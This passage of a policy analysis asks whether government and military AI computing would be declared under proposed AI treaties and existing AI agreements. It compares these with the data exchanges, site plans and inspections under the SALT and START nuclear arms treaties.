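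On day 1, domestic officials and members of the international verification effort would go to the major data centers to make sure nobody removes chips. If some of these sites belong to armed forces, the parties would have to agree on the special access rules under Article VII before the treaty enters into force. The draft has no procedure for reaching that agreement.

Unlike most confidence-building proposals, stage two includes computing hardware. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, suggested measures such as talks between militaries, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings of a 2023 workshop, organized by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, that discussed crisis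 hotlines, incident sharing, model documentation, watermarks, joint testing exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. These measures concern how armed forces behave and how AI systems perform. None involves counting chips, and a state can adopt most of them without revealing how much computing power it has. That probably makes them easier to agree on, but they can't provide a baseline for a later limit.

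### A regime for civilian AI only

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions for meeting minimum safety standards. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. The regime would cover only civilian AI, but this includes all AI unless the state directly controls its construction and wants it for sensitive work, such as military operations or intelligence.

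AI falls outside the regime only if it meets both conditions of the exclusion, state authority and a sensitive purpose. A model that a national weather service builds to forecast storms is therefore civilian, even though the state owns it, while one that an army builds to select targets is military. A general model that a company builds for the commercial market and later sells to a defense ministry is harder to classify. It is civilian under the definition, because the state did not direct its construction. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the context in which people apply the technology, which would make the ministry's copy military.

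The definition is even harder to apply to chips, because they can switch between civilian and military work. If an agreement exempted hardware based on the AI running on it, the same building would be added to and removed from the register as its work changed. If the agreement exempted whatever the defense ministry owns, the register would omit the ministry's own machines but include commercial computing that the ministry rents.

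Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies lead the field. In 2022 the US government invested an estimated $3 billion in AI and American companies about $47 billion, and industry produced the great majority of leading models. Second, they think civilian regulation is feasible now, since the leading AI states were already discussing domestic rules that could be extended internationally. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they don't want it to delay civilian regulation.

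They warn that competition between militaries can be much more severe than competition between companies, and that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. They consider regulating military AI urgent and want states to pursue it alongside civilian rules. They describe an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, covering both civilian and military uses, as a desirable goal that will take prolonged effort. Civilian rules could help in the meantime, because armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers and inspectors could try out their methods on companies first.

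These are good reasons for regulating companies first, but whether a military exemption does much harm depends on what the regime is trying to achieve. Trager and colleagues model their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which established that organization, does not apply to state aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service. The organization's standards still make airline passengers safer, because an air force that ignores a rule on airliner maintenance does not make airliners more dangerous. But under a limit on total computing or on the size of training runs, a single exempt military site could do exactly what the agreement forbids everyone else to do. Covering only civilian computing therefore suits the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, but it would be a poor model for a treaty like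 the one by Scher and colleagues.

Trager and colleagues also suggest exploring a registry of who owns specialized AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each piece, so that later governance efforts would know where computing capacity is. The recommendation does not mention state-owned chips, and the registry could be limited to civilian hardware, like the rest of the scheme. We think a complete registry would fit the stated purpose better, because chips can't be sorted by the AI they will run in future, and a registry with unexplained gaps would be of little use to those later efforts. Under either reading, tracking chips and other inputs would be an optional part of the regime.

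### Caps, tracking and audits

Other proposals approach state compute indirectly, by limiting training, following chips through the supply chain or auditing developers. The main provision of the treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 is a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. The cap can bind a government's own laboratories without any list of chips, but it is hard to enforce because other states can't tell whether a secret program has exceeded it if they don't know what hardware the program has. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the treaty, and that agency would soon have to ask for something like a declaration of chips.

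*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues, focuses more on hardware. Its "pause button" combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and components through the supply chain, and licensing. Tracking from the factory would help with state compute, because chips for ministries and companies come off the same production line and would be recorded before anyone had claimed an exemption. Negotiators would then have to decide whether governments may remove chips from the system, but other parties would at least see how many had been removed.

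Harack and colleagues argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful, which is relevant to all of these designs. An agreement on chips alone could therefore be worth having, even without rules on research or on how people use finished models. This argument supports leaving out stages of AI development, but not leaving out some chip owners. A state can't train a large model without chips, but if its own chips are exempt, it can easily train one without its companies.

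The most recent of these proposals is from November 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If restraint is rational for a state, it should also be rational for its defense ministry, and a government that restrained its companies while racing in its own laboratories would lose most of the benefit. Audits of government laboratories would be harder to arrange than audits of companies, because the auditors would need access to classified work. Declaring hardware would require less disclosure than an audit and could come first.

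The table compares the two treaty texts, the staged route toward the fuller one, and the civilian regime with its proposed registry.

| Proposal | Government-owned chips | Level of detail | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Covered, with lighter foreign access at sensitive sites | Serialized where identifiers exist, with location, type, quantity and interconnects; updated at least every 90 days | The Coalition Technical Body, which passes everything to the US and China |
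| Scher and colleagues, stage one | Not mentioned | "Limited declarations", contents undefined | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues, stage two, US and China | Not mentioned; depends on what counts as "high-consequence" | Purpose, capabilities and hardware of each system, with data center locations and capacities; yearly | The other government, in confidence |
| Scher and colleagues, stage two, other states | Not mentioned | Number of data centers and large models above a threshold; voluntary | Not specified |
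| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Covered, with verification adapted to national-security sensitivity | Same register as the full agreement above | The International Superintelligence Agency |
| Trager and colleagues, certification regime | Exempts AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes; no separate rule for chips | Tracking of chips is optional | Not specified |
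| Trager and colleagues, hardware registry | Not mentioned | Owner and unique identifier of each piece of hardware | Not specified |

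## How existing AI agreements leave out defense and intelligence

Most of the AI texts that governments have adopted leave out military AI, as does the regime that Trager and colleagues propose. Some texts exclude systems based on their purpose, some based on who runs them, and some based on what a government considers necessary for its own security. Others never mention military AI. These differences would matter if negotiators copied one of the exclusions into a duty to declare chips.

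To compare these agreements, suppose a social-security agency owns a cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents. On weekdays the agency runs models that assess welfare claims, and on weekends it lends the whole cluster to the defense ministry. The ministry would need about six days of computing, or three weekends, to reach the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### The EU AI Act and the purpose of use

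The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 2(3), as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 2*, excludes systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

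The word "exclusively" makes it unclear how the Act applies to shared systems. If the ministry ran one of the agency's own models at weekends, the model would not be used exclusively for defense, and the Act might seem to apply all week. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a different reading. Its opening omits "exclusively" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*), and its last sentence puts a civilian system outside the Act when someone uses it for defense (copy by the German consultancy DATUREX). On that reading, the Act applies to the model from Monday to Friday but not at the weekend. This is workable for a law about use, because welfare claimants keep their protection whatever the ministry does at the weekend.

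The exclusion grew during the negotiations. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, compares the early drafts. The European Commission first proposed to exempt only systems for "military purposes", and the Slovenian presidency of the Council then added national security. The final text also includes "defence" and the phrase about the type of entity.

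Article 2(3) has another part, which preserves the member states' own powers over national security. This looks like permission for each government to decide for itself what the Act covers, but EU judges have limited such claims. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with that case law. A treaty on chips would probably have no court with comparable power over a defense ministry. (EU states also have a separate treaty right to withhold security information.)

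The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring declarations of computing power. A developer must notify the Commission when it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, and must document the computing resources it used. But these duties apply to models that developers put on the EU market. A ministry that trained a model for its own use would not have to notify the Commission, and even a company doesn't have to declare how many chips it owns.

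### The Council of Europe's two clauses

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but treats national security and national defense in separate paragraphs with different legal effects.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect "its national security interests", though it may choose to do so. The word "its" leaves the first judgment about those interests to the government concerned. The activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, a condition the European Commission (2025) restates in its proposal for the EU to join. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls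 the clause a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the official explanatory report, the clause applies to any type of entity. However, the Council of Europe (2024) states in the explanatory report's introduction that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Under Article 3(4), which is stricter, matters relating to national defense "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, with no conditions and no choice for the government. The Commission points out that this exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps the organization out of defense. The preamble allows states to add further instruments to the convention, so they could later agree on rules for intelligence agencies, but they would need a different organization to agree on rules for armies.

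In the example, the convention applies to the welfare models during the week. At weekends, the defense ministry's work falls outside it automatically. If the weekend user were an intelligence agency instead, its government could choose whether to apply the convention. If it chose not to, it would have to meet the human-rights condition.

### UN resolutions and the safety summits

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". A Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity followed in July 2024 with the same limit. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain.

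None of these resolutions defines the military domain. The definition could depend on the task, which would divide a computer's time between military and civilian work as the AI Act does, or on the user, or on who owns the building. Nobody has had to settle the question because the resolutions impose no duties on the owners of computers. It could matter if governments gave the new bodies more to do. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a binding agreement on a few extreme dangers, including the misuse of advanced AI for military harm. The agreement would cover models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also show exceptional capabilities. The dialogue would host the negotiations and the panel would review the threshold. Neither body's present mandate covers the military part, so the Assembly would first have to widen both mandates.

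The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU adopted at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, does not exclude defense or intelligence and never mentions armed forces. Its general language about safe AI arguably covers a defense ministry's work, but it makes no specific request of governments that run their own models. It calls only for "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned that AI could help "non-state actors" acquire chemical or biological weapons, but did not mention states' own programs.

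Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising to assess severe risks from their most capable models and to be open about how they do it. The commitments exclude governments based on who the actor is, because they bind only the organizations that signed. The agency and the ministry in the example didn't sign, so the commitments would not apply to the cluster on any day. State-owned organizations could sign, and one of the sixteen, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

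### The same clauses in a register of chips

These exclusions would have different effects under a duty to declare hardware, because the 2,000 chips stay in the building when the user changes. A rule that exempted clusters used "exclusively" for defense would keep the shared cluster on the register, since it does civilian work five days a week, but the ministry could avoid declaring its chips by refusing to share them. Without the word "exclusively", the government would have to add the cluster to the register every Monday and remove it every Saturday, or declare only five-sevenths of it to reflect its civilian use.

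An exemption based on ownership gives more consistent results. The social-security agency owns the cluster, so the register would include it all week. But the government could exempt the cluster by transferring ownership to the defense ministry and letting the agency borrow it from Monday to Friday, even though the machines and their use would stay the same.

If each government decided what its security requires, it could leave a cluster out of its declaration all week by arguing that a ministry needs it available at short notice. Other parties could not contest this without seeing the information the government was withholding, and they would not know whether it had left out 2,000 chips or 200,000.

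Not mentioning defense and intelligence would have nearly the opposite effect in a treaty from the one it has in the Bletchley Declaration. International law treats ministries and armies as organs of a single state, so a binding duty to declare all clusters, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, includes the army's. Of the four approaches, silence is the only one that would leave a register complete, although lawyers could dispute that such a duty covers military clusters.

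### Agreements that do address military AI

Governments have also adopted several texts specifically about armed forces. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, where the United States presented a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding. Its endorsers agree to review new systems for compliance with the law of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems rigorously and be able to switch them off.

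The declaration also calls for the methods, data sources and documentation behind a military system to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning each state's own military. Endorsers are supposed to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration, but this concerns policies and procedures, so an endorser could comply fully without telling anyone how many chips it has.

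The REAIM summits have produced broader statements of principle. The 2023 text called on governments and others to use military AI responsibly, and the 2024 Seoul text added detail on human control, including over nuclear weapons. According to Reuters, the text from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, encouraged states to share information on their national oversight arrangements where this was consistent with national security. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a declaration, but it covers only procedures and lets each government decide what to withhold.

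In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that asked for states' views. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole, which affirmed that international law applies and again asked the Secretary-General to collect views. A follow-up in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. States can choose how much detail to include in their views, but the Assembly has not asked them for an inventory of their military AI.

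| Text | Support | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, India |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | US, China |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 votes in favor | Russia and North Korea voted against |

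Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, judged the 2023 initiatives to be nonbinding coalitions around "watered-down or abstract norms". Support has since weakened. The United States and China, the two states with the most AI computing, both endorsed the Hague text, but neither endorsed the recent one from A Coruña, although it asked for no figures and imposed no limits. The US refusal may be due more to Washington's current dislike of multilateral AI texts than to military secrecy. Still, both states turned down a text that was much easier to accept than a requirement to list their computing sites.

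### Two initiatives from November 2026

The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led program to secure the supply chains behind AI. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies," which include components, software and manufacturing capabilities, and "critical infrastructure," which includes ports, energy networks and information technology systems. A government data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure, but the signatories would have agreed only to protect it, with no duty to report it. They also list unauthorized exposure of data from such systems among the dangers. Declaring a data center under a treaty would be authorized, but the signatories' emphasis is on keeping information confidential.

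The declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export controls, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. The signatories have proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. A related American project, the Silicon Highway, would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records to verify sensitive cargo, beginning in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received the project's contract by mid-November. If the system ever covered AI chips, its records could help check a country's declared total by showing what had passed through customs, but they would not show which agency was using the chips a year later.

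Britain's proposal may be more relevant. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the guardrails mentions chips, data centers, armed forces or intelligence agencies.

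A defense ministry that trains its own advanced model is a developer in the ordinary sense, so the guardrails could apply to it. The announcement suggests that Burnham has companies in mind, since it describes conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and offers companies independent evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's proposed standards, due for publication before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, may clarify whether state developers count. The same announcement gives a small sign of how governments approach such questions, since a British cybersecurity bill will place new duties on private data centers, while ministers have so far promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services.

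The G20 would be a useful forum because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India. But the compact as announced is about how developers manage risks. Even if it covered defense ministries, they could report an incident without declaring the cluster where it happened.

### Arguments for and against leaving defense out

The legal case for an exclusion starts with sovereignty. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and Recital 24 adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That law restricts how armies fight, including when they use AI, but it has no general rule about how much computing they may own or must disclose. Csernatoni calls the result a regulatory void. She also doubts that security requires purely national control, because the technology's effects cross borders and EU states already cooperate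 through the European Defence Fund.

Excluding defense and intelligence can also attract members to an agreement. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* treats such exclusions as a usual concession when many nations have to be satisfied. The UN record fits this view, because the Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI in 2024 without a vote, while Russia and North Korea opposed the one on military AI. The comparison is limited evidence, though, because none of the three resolutions required much of anyone. States might object just as strongly to a civilian text that made them hand over a register. Stauffacher argues that broad support for binding rules depends mainly on whether poorer countries get access to AI in return. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives.

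The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption even with defense and intelligence excluded, and a dispute over intelligence agencies could have delayed it further. But a computing agreement reached early with a large exemption might achieve little and be difficult to reopen.

Governments also fear revealing where their computing is, and attacks in June 2026 gave that fear some support. Stauffacher recounts that attackers struck large commercial data centers in the Gulf on the grounds that they supported an enemy's military operations, and that the failures spread to banking and transport in neighboring states. A defense ministry could reasonably conclude that it should tell nobody where its computing is, but secrecy about military customers also endangers civilians who share the building. Nor did secrecy protect these sites, since the attackers found a military reason to strike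 them without any treaty register.

The main argument against the exclusions is that nobody can reliably tell which systems they cover. ECNL considers it impossible to define in advance a technology that serves only national security. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that was sold for security purposes but that governments allegedly abused and used in ordinary law enforcement. ECNL also asks whether a facial-recognition system on a peacekeeping mission has a military purpose. Chips are even harder to classify than these fairly specialized kinds of software because they can switch tasks from one day to the next. Stauffacher acknowledges that rules based on computing thresholds assume that AI infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable, and that military use of commercial clouds has already weakened this assumption.

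Governments could include military chips in an agreement and still protect their secrets by limiting which details they disclose, which states receive those details, and what access inspectors get. None of the adopted AI texts does this, because none provides for declaring chips.

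## How the START treaties exchanged data on nuclear forces

For most of the three decades before 2023, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, told each other how many long-range nuclear weapons they had and where they kept them. They did this under two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010, which expanded on a much shorter list from the 1970s. The two sides controlled which details they disclosed, who else saw those details and how closely inspectors could look. The parties to an agreement on military computing would have to do the same.

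### Soviet numbers in the SALT talks

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, the Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its forces, so both sides worked from American intelligence estimates of Soviet weapons. By one well-known account, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in his delegation. The interim agreement of 1972 froze construction of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) without stating how many either side had. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. The freeze could work without a starting figure because satellites would detect new silos.

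In the talks on the next agreement, SALT II, the two sides disagreed widely on how to make unlike forces equal, according to a history at the Federation of American Scientists. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled a framework at Vladivostok in November 1974 that limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Applying that limit required knowing how many each side had, so the Americans pressed for a jointly agreed data base. When the Soviets finally accepted, their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly told his American counterpart that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history.

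The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II data base in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The Federation of American Scientists' copy has ten entries for each country, four of which are zero for both. The United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and 574 heavy bombers, for a total of 2,284. The Soviet Union declared 1,398, 950 and 156, for a total of 2,504. That was 104 above the treaty's ceiling, so it would have to scrap that many. The data base gave no locations or serial numbers, and the treaty provided for no inspections.

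According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the US Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The parties had promised to update the figures when the treaty entered into force, but the treaty never did.

### Coordinates and site diagrams under START I

The two presidents signed START I in Moscow on July 31, 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 "accountable" warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) calls it the largest and most complex arms control treaty in history. A memorandum of data listed the weapons by type and by base, a change from the national totals the two sides had used before.

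Each side also drew a plan of every facility that the other could inspect. The first set was due 30 days after signature, according to the memorandum's text at the Federation of American Scientists. The plans were to scale and showed boundaries, road and rail entrances, and reference points with coordinates. For a missile base, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* also requires the plan to show the major roads between the maintenance facility and the silos. Inspectors could therefore tell in advance where the area they could search ended, and which gates a missile might leave through while they were travelling to the site.

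American coordinates were normally unclassified, but the Soviet Union did not want the public to see its own, according to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The two governments therefore put coordinates and site plans into a separate agreement that they did not publish. The Senate received a copy with a classified analysis. Since the United States had the list, the Soviet Union was concealing its bases from its own citizens and from third countries.

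Even the other side received silo positions only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, according to another part of the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, so rounding could misplace a silo by about 900 meters from north to south. The rounding can't have protected much, because satellites photograph silos, but it meant neither military had to hand over exact aim points. If two facilities were too close together to tell apart, the other side could ask for more detail. The same rounding would be awkward for a computing cluster in a city, where an inspector might have to choose among hundreds of buildings.

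Each side sent a complete update every six months and reported most changes within five days. Under the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol START Treaty*, a notice of a change gave the number and type of weapons, their location, the date and, for missiles on mobile launchers, unique identifier data. According to notes on the protocol at the Federation of American Scientists, governments could send the coordinates for the six-monthly updates separately. This let them handle the most sensitive part of the update under stricter rules. The department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty* classes some notices as non-releasable, including notices about identifiers and the accidental loss of a weapon.

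The two sides began checking each other's weapons before START I was in force. Within 240 days of signature, each side had to exhibit its weapons to the other's inspectors, who came in teams of up to 15 instead of the usual ten because there were so many weapons to see. Regular inspections would start 45 days after entry into force, beginning with baseline inspections to compare the first declared figures with what was at each base. Negotiators realized that 45 days was too short to approve lists of inspectors, so a side agreement had the two governments exchange the lists at least 30 days before the treaty took effect. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sends monitors to major data centers on day 1 but has no procedure for agreeing beforehand on access to military ones. Short side agreements that take effect on signature, as used for START I, are one way to fill that gap.

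The United States could also monitor the production of mobile missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Counting these missiles as they left the factory made sense because they were the hardest weapons to count afterward.

### The New START database

New START entered into force on February 5, 2011, and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, site plans were due 45 days after signature and the first full set of data 45 days after entry into force. Each side then had 30 days after the end of every six-month period to update the whole database. Individual changes had to be reported within five days, except for changes in warhead numbers, which the parties reported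 only every six months.

The database covered each type of missile, launcher and heavy bomber, the facilities that housed them, and technical characteristics that inspectors could check. Each country marked every one of its missiles and bombers with a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers. START I had required identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers. The two countries sent the data through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow connected by a direct link.

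In SALT II the two sides signed a statement of "agreed data". Under New START each side declared its own figures, and the other could receive them without accepting that they were correct. This suits intelligence agencies, because a government can compare a rival's declaration with its own estimate without revealing how much it knows. The same arrangement would suit them for declarations of AI chips, since any secret estimate of Chinese or American military computing would probably depend on sources that the other side could shut off if it discovered them.

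The treaty also had counting rules that made it unnecessary to look inside a weapon. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Each reentry vehicle (the part of a missile that delivers a weapon to its target) also counted as one, even if the weapon was not nuclear. A "warhead" was therefore a unit for counting, much like an H100-equivalent. A register of chips could similarly count a processor in full whether it was used to design weapons or forecast the weather.

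Each government could publish anything about its own forces and the main totals for both sides. Publishing anything else about the other side's forces required consent in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. The treaty specifically protected coordinates, identifiers and site plans.

The first published totals, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, describe the forces on the day the treaty took effect. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521. Anyone could see from these totals that the United States had to cut its deployed forces, while Russia's were already within the limits. Each country also had to reduce its total of deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers to the limit of 800. The United States had 1,124 and Russia had 865.

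### One missile from factory to inspection

For example, Russia exhibited its truck-mounted RS-24 ICBM and the missile's launcher early in the treaty's life, according to a 2012 U.S. State Department fact sheet. This let the Americans compare them with the technical data in the database.

Each RS-24 missile came under the treaty when it left the factory. Because the RS-24 burns solid fuel, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before each one left, which helped American satellites track it. Russia also gave each missile an identifier. The notification forms that the U.S. Department of Defense publishes are short and standardized. The form for a prototype missile has fields for technical data, identifier, location and date of change.

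The missile could travel only between declared facilities, for no more than 30 days at a time, and Russia had to report the trip. Once soldiers loaded it into a launcher at its base, it counted toward the limit of 700, and Russia had five days to report the loading. Russia reported the number of warheads on it only as part of the next six-monthly total.

The loaded truck could then drive anywhere in Russia. The treaty required the launcher to have a declared home base but did not restrict where it patrolled, because a missile that can hide is likely to survive a first strike, and the negotiators considered this stabilizing. The United States knew how many of these missiles Russia had, but not always where to target them. A data center stays at its declared address, so it would not have this protection.

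The United States could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and eight more at other sites. At a missile base, Russian officers first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The American inspectors then chose one missile, and the Russians opened its front end with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count the objects without seeing their design. This is an example of managed access, in which the host may hide secrets unrelated to compliance. The inspectors could also read identifiers and compare them with the database. They saw inside only about one in 50 Russian missiles and bombers a year, but Russia did not know in advance which ones they would choose.

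To take the missile off the books, Russia had to destroy or convert it by an agreed procedure and send another notice.

### The record and the breakdown

The system worked as designed for about nine years. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By early 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to State Department figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about six notifications a day for ten years. Nearly 860 of them came in the last six months of that period, and at that pace the total would have passed 25,000 by February 2023.

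Inspections stopped first, when both governments suspended them in spring 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. In January 2023 Washington accused Russia for the first time of violating the treaty (Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023)). But notifications continued for almost three years without inspections, including during the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

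In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, citing American support for Ukraine. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and lists what Russia stopped providing, including notifications, data updates and telemetry (the signals a missile sends during a test flight). Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

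The United States responded by withholding its own treaty data and refusing Russian inspections. It still published its national totals that year, as Defense Daily's *U.S. Publishes Nuclear Weapons Numbers as Russia Ignores Treaty Obligations* reported. Publishing the totals carried little risk because they revealed no locations. The confidential details were more valuable to Russia, so withholding them put more pressure on it, though not enough to change its position.

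How much the United States could still learn without Russian data is relevant to chips. American officials detected no large-scale activity above the limits, but in three successive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. They concluded that Russia may have exceeded it by a small number for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists attributes that assessment to national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. American officials could track launchers remotely, but without inspections they were less sure how many warheads the missiles carried.

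New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. Xiaodon Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, and that Washington never formally replied. President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and US officials want one that also covers China. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on February 11 that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. A senior State Department official said on February 17 that he knew of no informal deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's offers in those months did not include resuming data exchange.

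Some notices are given under other agreements, which did not expire with New START. When Russia suspended the treaty, it promised to keep telling the United States about test launches of long-range missiles, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. A 1989 agreement also requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. It has no end date, and either side must give 12 months' notice to leave. These notices help prevent one side from mistaking a test or exercise for an attack, but they don't include how many weapons the other side has.

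Russia stopped giving data three years before the treaty's limits ended, because of a war unrelated to the accuracy of anyone's declarations. A state could leave a register of chips just as quickly. The other parties would keep the old data, but data on chips lose their value much faster than data on missiles.

### Missiles and chips compared

Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2011 and 526 in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Although Russia replaced many of them in between, a six-month-old total was rarely far wrong. By contrast, Huawei's data center at Horinger doubled its capacity in one summer. If a military cluster grew that fast, a twice-yearly declaration could show only half its actual capacity just before each update. The 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues would reduce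 the error but not remove it.

Chips are also far more numerous than launchers and bombers. When New START began, the two countries had about 2,000 launchers and bombers between them and sent roughly one notification a year for each. At that rate, a single data center with 100,000 chips would generate about 270 notifications a day. Software could process them, but most would be about broken or replaced parts, and analysts would struggle to spot the important ones. Notifications about servers or whole clusters would be closer to the volume the START centers handled.

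Large numbers are less of a problem for inspection, because inspectors can take samples. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips by serial number and 5% of them are missing. If inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random from the list, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding that at least one is missing. They would need about the same sample for a million chips. As with missiles, though, even if a declared site matches its declaration perfectly, inspectors learn nothing about a building that the state left off the list.

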